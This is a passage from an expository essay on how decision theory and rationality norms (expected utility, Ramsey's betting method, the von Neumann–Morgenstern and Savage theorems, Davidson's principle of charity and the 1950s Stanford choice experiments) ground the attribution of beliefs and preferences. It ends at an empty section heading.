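# Why Rationality Is the Standard for Attributing Beliefs and Preferences

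## What are the rational patterns, and what is it to attribute a belief or a preference?

To attribute a belief or a preference to someone is to say what she thinks is true or what she would rather have. People do this constantly, mostly on the evidence of what others say and do. Many philosophers and decision theorists hold that the practice depends on a standard of rationality. On their view, an observer finds out what a person thinks and wants by looking for beliefs and wants that make sense of her conduct. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, defines "makes sense" more precisely. Her beliefs should not contradict one another, her preferences should not be circular (such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), and she should choose the option that is best given her own beliefs and preferences.

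A woman looks out of the window on her way to work, turns back and picks up an umbrella. The obvious explanation is that she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry. The explanation needs both the belief and the desire, since she would leave the umbrella behind if she expected rain but enjoyed getting wet, or if she hated getting wet but expected sun. She must also believe that umbrellas keep water off, though this usually goes unsaid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) uses the same example to show that no belief has a characteristic behaviour of its own, because the behaviour changes with the person's other beliefs and desires. Philosophers call this the holism of the mental. It makes attribution harder than it looks, because an observer cannot infer the belief from her behaviour without assuming something about the desire, or vice versa.

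### Beliefs, desires and preferences

Believing that it will rain and wanting it to rain are both propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and "snow is white" and its German translation, "Schnee ist weiss", express the same one. Different people can take different attitudes to the same proposition. A farmer hopes that it will rain, a woman with an umbrella fears that it will, and a forecaster merely believes that it will.

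Beliefs and desires differ in what is usually called their direction of fit. A belief should fit the world, while a desire is satisfied only if the world comes to fit it (*Propositional Attitudes*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Someone who believes it will rain is mistaken if the day stays dry, but someone who wants a dry day has made no mistake if it rains. Belief also differs from other ways of representing things in that it should be true. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant. Imagining this isn't wrong just because it is false, but believing it would be a defect, even if the belief made the person a more confident cook.

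Belief also comes in degrees. Formal models measure credence, or strength of belief, on a scale from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true) (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025, *Belief*). A credence of 0.6 in rain may be enough for the woman to go back for her umbrella.

Preference is a comparison between options. Decision theorists start from weak preference. A person weakly prefers A to B, written A ≽ B, if she considers A at least as good as B. She strictly prefers A if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and she is indifferent if both hold. A utility is a number that represents an option's place in her preferences, with higher numbers for options she likes better. It need not measure pleasure, although Bentham and Mill used the word that way, and the preferences it represents need not be selfish. For example, a father who would die to save his child has a higher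 utility for the outcome in which the child lives.

Economists who work with "revealed preference" identify a preference with what a person chooses or would choose. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), instead think of it as a judgement that one option is better than another. On their view, this judgement explains the choice, so it cannot be the choice itself.

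### The norms

Beliefs are logically consistent if they could all be true together. Someone who believes both that Paris is in France and that it is not violates the norm of consistency. But we don't call someone irrational for missing an inconsistency that is very hard to find. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, mentions the logician Gottlob Frege, whose axioms for arithmetic turned out to be inconsistent. Desires don't have to be consistent. A person can want to stay in bed and also want to see the sunrise from the hill, but she cannot sensibly plan to do both.

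For credences the counterpart of consistency is obedience to the axioms of probability. Writing P(X) for her credence in X, they are:

- P(X) ≥ 0 for every proposition X;
- P(X) = 1 if X is a logical truth;
- P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y) if X and Y cannot both be true.

A woman's credences in rain and in no rain must add up to 1, because "it will rain or it will not" is a logical truth. If she gives 0.6 to each, she makes much the same mistake as the person with two opinions about Paris.

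Preferences have two basic norms, completeness and transitivity. Completeness requires that, for any options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. Transitivity requires that A ≽ C whenever A ≽ B and B ≽ C. For example, if someone likes the umbrella at least as much as the raincoat, and the raincoat at least as much as the hat, she should like the umbrella at least as much as the hat. Completeness is the more doubtful norm. Suppose she is asked to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to the age of sixty. If preference is just choice, she satisfies completeness automatically, because she has to pick something. If preference is a judgement, she may have no view, and it is hard to see why that would be a failing. When both norms hold over a finite set of options, we can always assign the options utilities that match her ranking.

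Expected utility ties credence and preference to action. The expected utility of an act A is a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

The sum runs over the outcomes o. U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P_A(o) is her credence that it will come about, supposing that she does A. The norm is to choose an act with the highest expected utility. In the umbrella example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, her credence in rain is 0.6. Being dry but carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has 0, and being dry with her hands free has 10.

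EU(take) = 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5

EU(leave) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

5 > 4, so she should take the umbrella.

If the three utilities are changed to 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so she should leave it. Her choice therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between the utilities as well as their order. Carrying the umbrella used to lie halfway between the worst outcome and the best, and now it lies only a third of the way up. With the original utilities she should take the umbrella whenever her credence in rain is above 1/2, and with the new ones only when it is above 2/3. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary. The original 0, 5 and 10 could become 32, 41 and 50, as when Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit, without changing what she should do.

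An observer has to do these calculations in reverse. If he sees her carrying the umbrella and assumes that she maximises expected utility, he can conclude that her credence in rain has reached some threshold. But the threshold depends on her utilities, which he also cannot see.

All of these norms concern how a person's attitudes relate to one another. They don't settle what anyone should want, so a woman who loves getting soaked and leaves her umbrella at home satisfies them. Buchak's *Decision Theory* compares the axioms for preference to the laws of logic, because we can check whether a person's preferences obey them without asking what the preferences are about. The norms also don't settle whether a person's beliefs fit her evidence or whether her desires are for anything worth having. A rational pattern, then, is a set of attitudes and actions related in the ways these norms describe.

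### What makes it true that she believes it will rain?

According to representationalists, a person believes that it will rain if her mind contains a representation with that content, which she can use when she reasons and when she decides how to get what she wants. Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of the view, took such representations to be sentences in an inner language of thought. Others have proposed something more like maps. The choice matters for rationality because moving a mountain on a map immediately changes its distance from everything else, whereas changing one sentence in a long list leaves the others as they were until somebody works out the consequences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, inner sentences therefore make it easier to understand how a person could end up with conflicting beliefs.

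For a dispositionalist, it is enough that she is disposed to behave as a person with that belief would. She reaches for the umbrella, says yes when a colleague asks whether it will rain, and shows surprise at a blue sky. Suppose an alien, Rudolfo, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that he believes tax returns are due in April, whatever is inside his head. Early dispositionalists hoped to define belief by outward behaviour alone. This failed partly because behaviour also depends on other beliefs and desires. Someone who expects rain may not take an umbrella if she doesn't mind getting wet, and a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong may keep quiet about it. Most later dispositionalists allow the description to include other attitudes and private dispositions, such as feeling surprise or silently drawing a conclusion.

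Suppose that a woman called Heddy boards up her windows, makes some phone calls and stocks up on provisions. A physicist who tracked her body's movements would see nothing to connect these actions. An observer can explain them together by supposing that she believes a hurricane may be coming and wants to get through it safely. Interpretivists, most prominently Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett, hold that Heddy has this belief if the best interpretation of her as a whole includes it. They hold that no further fact behind the pattern in her behaviour could show the best interpretation to be wrong. If two interpretations do equally well but disagree about a belief, there may be no truth about whether she has it.

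Mandelbaum and Ballarini class dispositionalists and interpretivists together as "superficialists", who treat a belief rather like a personality trait such as extraversion, which nobody expects to trace to a single inner state. Rational norms have a different role in each of the three theories. Interpretivists need them to say what makes one interpretation better than another. Dispositionalists include inference and sensible action among the dispositions of a believer. Representationalists need the least, but even they need something, since a stored sentence that never led to a conclusion or guided an act would hardly function as a belief. They can, however, describe this function as what beliefs typically cause, without saying how a believer ought to think or act.

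### Condition, standard, assumption

People who say that rationality is "the norm" for belief and preference may have any of three things in mind.

They may mean that a state must at least mostly satisfy the norm to be a belief or preference at all. This is a constitutive norm. Ludwig defends the idea with everyday examples. Nobody would say, for instance, that a man believes there is a gun in the desk drawer if he had no idea that guns fire bullets or that drawers open. "Constitutive" also has a weaker sense, in which the rule must be in force but people need not mostly follow it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009), the ban on spearing is constitutive of ice hockey in this sense. People are not playing ice hockey unless the ban is in force, but a player who spears an opponent is still playing. The claim that thought requires rationality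 is usually the stronger one, that thinkers mostly follow the norms.

A norm can also be evaluative, a standard for judging attitudes that a person already has. The would-be chef does believe that he runs a restaurant, but by this kind of standard his belief is a bad one. Some philosophers doubt that the nature of belief involves even an evaluative norm. They argue that calling a belief correct may only classify it as true, and that we need a further premise, such as that people have an interest in the truth, to conclude anything about what they ought to believe.

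Finally, rationality can be the interpreter's working assumption. Someone deciphering a letter in terrible handwriting will get further by assuming that its author could spell than by assuming nothing. That assumption is useful even though correct spelling is not a condition of being a word. Buchak contrasts assuming rationality with using it as a standard. A theorist who judges people asks whether each of their preferences is rational, while a theorist who interprets them assumes that they are more or less rational. Suppose a woman generally carries an umbrella when the forecast puts rain at 50% or more, but one morning leaves it behind under a black sky. The interpreter attributes this to carelessness rather than concluding that she has started to enjoy getting wet.

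Carelessness of that kind is a failure of rationality, and only things subject to rational norms can fail in this way. Hofweber and colleagues illustrate this by comparing a person who has contradictory beliefs with a toaster. The person is irrational because the norms apply to him and he breaks them. The toaster is arational because the norms do not apply to it, so even a malfunction would not make it irrational. We therefore have to ask whether a candidate for rationality is subject to the norms and, if so, how well it meets them.

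If rationality is a constitutive norm, the answers are not independent. If the person with the contradictory beliefs contradicts himself about more and more things, and acts with less and less regard for what he supposedly wants, then at some point, Ludwig argues, it becomes unclear whether there is an agent there with beliefs to criticise. On this view there is a limit, though a vague one, to how irrational someone can be and still be a thinker. Someone who regards rationality purely as a standard for judging attitudes has no reason to accept this limit.

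This double use of the norms is peculiar. Doctors have a standard for healthy blood pressure and a separate cuff for measuring it, and they don't assume that a patient is healthy in order to take a reading. But people seem to do something very similar with beliefs and preferences. They work out what the woman with the umbrella thinks by supposing that, on the whole, she thinks well. Why should standards for good thinking also be a way to find out what someone thinks?

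## How can beliefs and preferences be worked out from choices?

A friend offers a woman a choice between £15 and a ticket that pays £100 if it rains tomorrow. She takes the £15. Perhaps she doubts that it will rain, or perhaps she expects rain but has little use for the extra money. If u stands for her utility and P for her credence, and she maximises expected utility, her choice shows only that

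u(£15) ≥ P(rain) × u(£100) + P(no rain) × u(£0)

The zero and the unit of utility are arbitrary, so we can set u(£0) = 0 and u(£100) = 1. The inequality then becomes u(£15) ≥ P(rain), which still has two unknowns. A credence of 0.1 and a utility of 0.2 satisfy it, and so do a credence of 0.8 and a utility of 0.9. As with the umbrella, an observer cannot work out either without knowing the other. Lee (2010), in *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology*, calls this the problem of "epistemic interdependence".

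The observer could assume one of the unknowns. Suppose the friend varies the cash until the woman is indifferent between it and the ticket, which happens at £15. If her utility is proportional to money, her credence in rain is 0.15. If instead she believes a forecast of 25%, then u(£15) is 0.25. Experimenters around 1950 tried both approaches. Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee told their subjects the true odds of some bets on poker dice, assumed that the subjects' credences matched, and calculated utilities. Others assumed that utility was proportional to money and calculated credences. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, saw no more reason to accept one assumption than the other.

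### Ramsey's method

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already found a way to avoid both assumptions in his essay "Truth and Probability", written in 1926 and published in 1931, after his death. He wanted to measure a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it. He did not think the strength of a person's feelings could measure it, since people feel almost nothing about the things they take for granted. Betting odds were the right kind of evidence, but an extra pound usually matters less to people the more they have, so he also needed to measure how much the prizes mattered to the person betting.

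Suppes (2006), in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, sets out the method in modern notation. The method starts from the psychological theory that people act in the way they think most likely to get them what they want. Ramsey thought this theory was false but, like Newtonian mechanics, close enough to the truth to be useful.

The observer first looks for an event E to which the woman gives a credence of 1/2. Let E be that a die lands with one of three marked faces up. He offers her £100 if E happens and nothing otherwise, or nothing if E happens and £100 otherwise. She prefers £100 to nothing, but does not mind which of the two bets she gets. If she maximises expected utility, then

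P(E) × u(£100) + P(not-E) × u(£0) = P(E) × u(£0) + P(not-E) × u(£100)

If someone is indifferent between getting £100 if E is true and getting £100 if E is false, an observer can infer that P(E) = P(not-E) without knowing how much she wants £100. If she had thought E more likely than not, she would have preferred the money on E. To conclude that each credence is 1/2, the observer must also assume that the two add up to 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* point out.

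He can now use E to measure utilities. He finds that £40 for certain is exactly as good to her as £100 if E and nothing otherwise, so

u(£40) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.5

This step relies on expected utility again, because it treats the value of a gamble as the average of the values of its prizes. Someone who disliked gambling in itself might accept £30 instead of £40, and the observer would mistake her dislike of gambling for a fact about how she values money.

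Next he finds that she is indifferent between £15 for certain and a bet that pays £40 if E and nothing otherwise, so u(£15) = 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.25. This calculation uses the utility of £40 from the previous question, so he must assume that it has not changed. He must also assume that her credence in E is still 1/2, which it might not be if the die had just landed on a marked face three times running. Finally, he must assume that her preferences are transitive, because the numbers 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 have a fixed order and cannot represent preferences that go round in a circle.

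Finally, he returns to the rain. £15 for certain also matches the ticket that pays £100 if it rains and nothing otherwise. Therefore

0.25 = P(rain) × 1 + P(no rain) × 0

and her credence in rain is 0.25. An observer who assumed that utility was proportional to money would have put it at 0.15. The last step uses expected utility once more, and assumes that neither her view of the weather nor the value she places on £15 has changed since the earlier questions. Ramsey gave the general rule. If α for certain matches β if p is true and γ if p is false, then her credence in p is (u(α) − u(γ)) / (u(β) − u(γ)).

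The observer can check some of these assumptions by using the numbers to predict further choices. £15 matches both £40 on E and £100 on rain, so by transitivity she should be indifferent between the two bets. Or suppose that £68 for certain matches £100 if E and £40 otherwise. Then u(£68) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.75, and £40 lies halfway between £15 and £68 in utility. So £40 for certain should match £68 if E and £15 otherwise. If it doesn't, at least one assumption is wrong, though the observer can't tell which from that result alone.

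Ramsey also required E to be "ethically neutral", which has nothing to do with morality. A proposition is ethically neutral for someone if two possible worlds that differ only in whether it is true are always equally valuable to her. The roll of a die comes close. Suppose instead that E is the proposition that her football team wins on Saturday, and that £100 would be worth 1.5 times as much to her after a win, because she would spend it celebrating. If she is indifferent between getting £100 if the team wins and getting £100 if it doesn't, then P(win) × 1.5 = P(no win) × 1, so her credence in a win is 0.4. An observer who concluded from her indifference that it was 1/2 would be wrong, and the error would carry over into all his later measurements.

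Rain itself does not have to be neutral. Ramsey's prizes were whole possible worlds rather than sums of money, so a prize could include the weather. If we use money, we have to assume that £100 is worth the same to her on a wet day as on a dry one. Suppes remarks that Ramsey gave no sustained argument that there is an ethically neutral proposition with a credence of 1/2, but made its existence his first axiom. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, offers a representation theorem that does without such propositions. (A representation theorem is a proof that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility.)

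### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The best-known representation theorem comes from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are lists of prizes with a known probability for each. If p and r are lotteries, then αp + (1 − α)r is the lottery that leads to p with probability α and to r otherwise. The axioms are:

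- Ordering: ≽ is complete and transitive over all lotteries.
- Continuity: if p ≻ q ≻ r, there are numbers α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q ≻ βp + (1 − β)r. This excludes, for example, a prize so terrible that no chance of it, however small, is ever worth taking.
- Independence: for any r and any α greater than 0 and at most 1, p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r. Mixing the same chance of the same third lottery into both options makes no difference to which she prefers.

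Her preferences obey these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all lotteries p and q,

p ≽ q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x)

where p(x) is the probability that p gives to the prize x.

We can see why with the sums of money above. Take the best prize, £100, and the worst, £0. By continuity, for any prize in between there is some chance of £100, with nothing otherwise, that she likes exactly as much. For £40 it is 50% and for £15 it is 25%, and we use these chances as the utilities. Now consider a lottery with an equal chance of £40 and £15. Independence lets us replace each prize with the chance of £100 that matches it, so that the whole lottery is as good to her as a chance of £100 equal to

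1/2 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.25 = 0.375

This number is also the lottery's expected utility. The axioms imply that she prefers a larger chance of the best prize to a smaller one, so she ranks lotteries by their expected utilities.

Her preferences determine her utilities except for the choice of zero and unit. If v is another function that represents her preferences in this way, then v(x) = a × u(x) + b for some numbers a and b, with a greater than 0. The ratios between gaps in utility are therefore the same on every scale. For her, the gap between £40 and £100 is always twice the gap between £15 and £40. But her preferences don't determine whether she wants £100 more than her neighbour does, because we choose each person's unit separately.

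The theorem solves only half of the original problem. The probabilities are part of the description of the lotteries, so the theorem can't be used to find out her credence in rain.

### Savage's theorem

The statistician Leonard Savage derived credences and utilities together in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which Fishburn regards as the first complete theory of subjective expected utility. Savage distinguished states (rain or no rain), consequences (being wet or being dry) and acts (taking an umbrella). An act fixes a consequence for each state, and an event is a set of states.

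Write fAh for the act with the same consequences as f if the event A happens and the same as h if it does not. Likewise, xAy is the act that gives the consequence x if A happens and y otherwise. Savage's first six axioms are:

- ≽ is complete and transitive over all acts.
- fAh ≽ gAh if and only if fAk ≽ gAk. If two acts have the same consequences when it stays dry, her preference between them depends only on what they lead to when it rains. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
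- Unless she treats A as impossible, xAh ≽ yAh if and only if x ≽ y. If she prefers £100 to £40, she also prefers having £100 rather than £40 when it rains.
- If x ≻ y and z ≻ w, then xAy ≽ xBy if and only if zAw ≽ zBw. If she would sooner bet on rain than on E when the prize is £100, she would also do so when the prize is a holiday.
- There are consequences x and y such that x ≻ y. In other words, she isn't indifferent to everything.
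- If f ≻ g, then for any consequence x we can divide the states into finitely many events so small that changing the consequence of f, or of g, to x on any one of them leaves f ≻ g.

The seventh axiom extends the result to acts with infinitely many possible consequences. Roughly, if f is at least as good as every consequence that g could have, then f is at least as good as g.

Savage found credences first and utilities afterwards, whereas Ramsey did the reverse. If the woman would rather have £100 on rain than £100 on E, she thinks rain is more probable than E. The sixth axiom guarantees that there are always smaller events to compare with rain, such as particular runs of heads and tails in a long series of coin tosses, and these comparisons narrow her credence to a single number. Once every event has a credence, we can treat an act as a lottery and find her utilities much as von Neumann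 and Morgenstern did.

The theorem is that anyone who obeys the axioms ranks acts by expected utility, with exactly one probability function P and a utility function u that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. So her credences, unlike her utilities, do not depend on a choice of scale. But P is unique only if we assume that a consequence has the same utility in every state. Without that assumption, other pairs of credences and utilities fit the same preferences.

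Nobody could use Savage's axioms directly to measure someone's attitudes. The sixth requires infinitely many states, and Davidson and Suppes (1956), in *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*, objected that no one can compare an infinite list of alternatives. They thought that physicists could justify using infinite sets because their measurements were accurate, but that researchers studying choice had not yet shown that they could measure anything. Their own axioms need only a finite set of prizes, equally spaced in utility. Anyone who satisfies Ramsey's axioms also satisfies theirs, but not vice versa. However, their axioms give a weaker result about credence. They guarantee that a person's credences in an event and its opposite add up to 1, and that she never gives an event less credence than part of it, but not that her credence that one of two incompatible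 events will happen equals the sum of her credences in each.

### The method in the laboratory

Davidson and Suppes, both philosophers at Stanford, tried the method in 1954 with the psychologist Sidney Siegel. They described the experiment in their 1955 report and in the book *Decision Making: An Experimental Approach* (1957). Nineteen male students came through the university's employment service, expecting to staple papers for a dollar an hour. The experimenters offered them the chance to gamble with two hours' wages instead.

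The experimenters had difficulty finding an event to which students gave a credence of 1/2. Most students preferred to bet on one side of a coin, and the same happened with odd and even numbers on an ordinary die. The experimenters then had dice made with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three, or with similar pairs of syllables. All nineteen students treated these as even chances, to within a cent. The experimenters also switched between three dice, because a student who had seen the same syllable come up several times began to expect the other. For most of the session, they waited to roll the dice until the student had made all his choices, so that wins and losses along the way would not affect him.

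The experimenters assigned a utility of −1 to losing 4 cents and 1 to winning 6 cents. They then looked for a loss c such that a student was indifferent between losing 4 cents for certain and an even chance of winning 6 cents or losing c. Since 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × u(c) = −1, losing c has a utility of −3. Nobody can observe indifference directly, so the experimenters changed an amount until the student switched from one option to the other, and concluded that the exact amount lay between the amounts just before and after the switch. For one student, c was between 10 and 11 cents. The experimenters found amounts with utilities of 3, −5 and 5 in the same way. For this student, a utility of 3 corresponded to winning 11 to 12 cents, and 5 to winning 14 to 18 cents.

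These numbers predicted further choices. In one, the student chose between an even chance of losing 4 cents or winning x cents and an even chance of winning 6 or 11 cents. Someone trying to win the most money on average would switch to the first gamble once x passed 21 cents. On the utilities already measured, this student should switch when u(x) reached 5, which was somewhere between 14 and 18 cents, and he switched in that range.

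Fifteen of the nineteen passed all the checks of this kind. If utility had been proportional to money, all 60 measured ranges should have included the amount this assumption predicts, but only 20 did. The students' success on the checks is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because for about a third of them the experimenters had adjusted c by a cent or two to allow for a liking or dislike of gambling. They chose the adjustment to make one of the checks come out right, so that check was no longer an independent test for these students. Of the four who failed, two had been reluctant to gamble with their wages, and two were tense and seemed aware that they were choosing erratically. Davidson and colleagues stressed that a failed check showed only that the student's choices as a whole did not fit together, not that he had made a mistake in that particular choice.

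They then measured credences in seven of the students, using a die that could land on only four of its sides. For five of them, the measured credence in a given side was consistent across three different sets of stakes. It was below the true probability of 1/4 for four of these five, including one student for whom it was between 0.19 and 0.21. An observer who assumed that the students believed the true odds would have attributed the wrong credences to these four.

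At this time Davidson and his colleagues treated the rationality assumptions as hypotheses that an experiment could refute. Lee compares them to the frictionless plane in physics, a deliberate simplification that scientists can later correct. If the predictions failed, the experimenters would have to choose between giving up the theory and giving up their way of applying it to choices. Davidson later stopped treating the assumptions as refutable, and argued that nobody could have preferences without largely meeting such conditions.

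The experimenters did not take the theory to imply that someone will choose the same way next week, because it concerns what he prefers at a given time. But they could test whether his preferences had the right structure only if those preferences lasted as long as the experiment. When they called some students back after a few days or weeks, the old and new ranges overlapped in 42 of 48 comparisons, and four of the six failures came from one student. However, these were simple bets for a few cents. *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak 1958) starts from the observation that people often choose differently when they face the same options again, even if nothing relevant seems to have changed.

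### What does "preference" mean in these theorems?

The mathematics does not specify what the symbol ≽ stands for. In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955), Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes pointed out that mountains ranked by height and cars ranked by price satisfy the same ordering axioms as rational preferences. To apply the theorems to people, we have to decide what a preference is and what counts as evidence for it.

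They rejected the idea that a preference is simply an act of choosing. Suppose Mr S. chooses a full professorship at $5,000 over an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate post over an assistant professorship at $6,000. He then chooses the assistant post over the full professorship, because the difference in salary is large enough to outweigh the difference in rank. His preferences seem circular. But he made the choices at different times, and each could have come from a different, consistent ranking that lasted only a moment. If preferences were just individual choices, nobody could establish how he ranked more than two options. They concluded that a preference is better understood as a disposition that lasts for some time, with choices as evidence for it.

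Economists who identify preference with choice can accept much of this, because they usually count hypothetical choices too. They still disagree with most philosophers about whether a preference explains a choice or only describes it. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) calls the philosophers' view the mentalistic interpretation and the economists' view the behavioural one. On the behavioural interpretation, utilities and credences are also just convenient summaries of choices.

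The behavioural interpretation lets decision theory apply more widely. People choose out of habit, impulse or obligation as well as after careful thought, and researchers have applied the theory to rats and pigeons. If preferences are patterns of choice, one theory can cover all these cases without any assumption about what goes on inside the chooser.

The case for mentalism is that we usually want to know why someone chose as he did. In *Rational Causes*, Grüne gives the example of Hans, who is fond of his grandmother but cares even more about her money. Either motive would make sense of a visit to her, but he may have acted on only one. If "Hans prefers visiting to staying at home" means only that he visits, it doesn't tell us which motive he acted on. Grüne argues that an explanation must identify something causally relevant to the behaviour. He regards preferences as theoretical concepts,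 which we attribute using a theory rather than introspection.

Thoma agrees that explanations of this kind are worth having, but denies that mentalism provides them. Everyday explanations mention simple desires, such as wanting some coffee. The options in decision theory have to include everything that matters to the choice, so the preference would be for coffee in the morning, on a day when she isn't running late and there is enough left for her flatmate. Few people who reach for a mug have anything so specific in mind. Thoma therefore recommends reading the theory's preferences as patterns of choice and then inferring the simpler desires from those patterns. This seems a reasonable way to explain an unreflective choice of coffee. But Grüne's question about Hans still has to be answered when we infer the desires, and we need evidence besides the visit itself to tell greed from affection.

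A similar dispute arises about credence. Ramsey compared beliefs to electricity, which nineteenth-century physicists could study through its effects without knowing what it was. Suppes replies that physicists were not content to leave electricity as an unknown cause, and that Ramsey said too little about how to identify a belief or distinguish it from something merely imagined. Ramsey himself moved away from the psychological reading in a short 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, which treated the laws of probability as a condition of consistency on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility.

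Even on the behavioural interpretation, an observer cannot start from choices alone. Thoma accepts that the observer must describe the options in a way that fits the person's beliefs about them, since someone who picks up a mug of coffee thinking it is tea has not shown a preference for coffee. The Stanford experimenters ensured this fit by explaining the bets to the students in English. Likewise, the friend who offers the woman £15 or a ticket can learn about her credence in rain only if he already knows that she understands what the ticket is for.

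## Why would rationality be a condition of having beliefs and preferences at all?

By the early 1970s Davidson had come to think that rationality was more than an assumption experimenters make. He argued that people can be irrational about particular things, but that a creature whose attitudes were mostly incoherent would have no beliefs or preferences at all.

Davidson made the case in "Mental Events" (1970), "Psychology as Philosophy" (1974) and "Belief and the Basis of Meaning" (1974). His *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) reprints the first two.

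### Davidson's argument

1. What a person does depends on her beliefs and desires together. Which sentences she accepts depends on her beliefs together with what she means by her words.
2. So an interpreter cannot work out any of these separately. He has to attribute beliefs, desires and meanings all at once, as parts of a single theory of the person.
3. If he may attribute any amount of error and inconsistency, countless theories will fit everything she says and does.
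4. He can narrow them down only by looking for a theory that makes her largely consistent, largely right and largely sensible in what she does.
5. So nobody can have grounds for attributing beliefs and preferences to her without finding her largely rational.
6. There is nothing more to her beliefs and preferences than a fully informed interpreter could find out.
7. Therefore anyone who has beliefs and preferences is largely rational.

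Davidson never set the argument out in this form. Premise 3 is clearest in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism*, and premise 6 comes from his later essay, "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge". Steps 1 to 5 concern what an interpreter can find out, and only premise 6 turns them into a claim about the mind itself.

Davidson called working out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch "radical interpretation". Ellis's *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* uses an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. An interpreter notices that a stranger accepts the sentence "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. He may conclude that she means there is a rabbit, and believes it. But he could also conclude that she means there is a fox, and mistakes every rabbit for a fox. If she then feeds the animal a carrot, he can suppose that she thinks foxes eat carrots.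 By attributing enough further mistakes to her, he can keep the fox theory whatever she does. To rule out such theories, he has to assume that she is mostly right about what is in front of her and that her beliefs mostly agree with one another. Davidson called this assumption the principle of charity. Like the even-chance event in Ramsey's method, it lets the interpreter hold one unknown fixed while he solves for the other.

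The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a stronger and a weaker version of charity. On the stronger version, an interpreter tries to agree with the stranger as much as possible, while on the weaker he tries only to avoid attributing mistakes he can't explain. If the stranger says "Gavagai" when she sees a brown hat in long grass, this counts against translating the word as "rabbit" on the stronger version, but hardly at all on the weaker, because anyone might have mistaken the hat for a rabbit. Davidson's wording often suggests the stronger version, but his argument needs only the weaker.

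Suppes doubted that attributing a preference takes as much theory as premise 2 implies. Davidson had pointed out that a man who takes an apple rather than a pear may prefer whatever is on his left, or red things to yellow ones, and concluded that a theory of preference must include a theory of what people mean by their words. Suppes (1985), in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, replied that this is an ordinary problem of experimental design. Physicists also have to rule out rival causes, and psychologists have studied animals' preferences for different foods and sugar solutions without relying on language. This is a good objection to tying preference to language, but it does less damage to the link between preference and coherence, because an experimenter who swaps the apple and the pear to see whether the man still takes the apple is assuming that the man's tastes stay the same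 between trials.

### The comparison with measurement

Suppose we weigh three stones on a balance. Stone a sinks against b, b sinks against c, and c sinks against a. We can't give the stones weights, because no numbers satisfy w(a) > w(b) > w(c) > w(a). The result conflicts with two principles taken together:

- Transitivity: if x is heavier than y and y is heavier than z, then x is heavier than z.
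- Test: if x sinks when we weigh it against y, then x is heavier than y.

If we gave up transitivity, we could no longer use numbers for weights. If we gave up the test, it would be unclear what we had meant by "heavier". We could also say that one of the stones changed between weighings, perhaps by soaking up water. In practice we would suspect the stones or the balance long before transitivity. Davidson, who works through the same problem for "longer than", thinks we don't have to choose one of these answers. The principles of measurement depend on one another, and together they are part of our idea of what a rigid physical object is.

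Davidson thinks that rational coherence is part of our idea of belief and preference, just as transitivity is part of our idea of "heavier than". It is hard to describe an experiment that would convince us that "heavier than" is not transitive. He finds it almost as hard to say what would convince us that a man preferred a to b, b to c and c to a at the same time.

The comparison shows that we can't assign utilities to someone whose preferences are circular, but not that she has no preferences. In rock, paper, scissors, "beats" is circular, so we can't give each move a number for its strength, but rock still beats scissors. To rule out circular preferences, Davidson needs a reason to think that preference is more like weight than like "beats". The case of Mr S., an academic whose choices between three posts were circular, suggests that it may not be. If he really did follow the rule "take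 the higher rank unless the difference in pay is large", then his circular preferences came from a rule that anyone can understand.

The comparison also raises the problem of how much coherence to demand. A single circle of stones, each heavier than the next, would prevent us from ranking any of them consistently, and Lee reports that Davidson was still writing in 2001 that one failure of transitivity would make the whole theory false. But Davidson also accepted that people are sometimes irrational, and asked only that they be rational to a large degree. He can hold both views only if most circles in people's choices don't reflect their real preferences, just as the readings of a sticky balance don't reflect real weights. He had experimental evidence that this is true of some circles.

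### The experiment with Carlsmith

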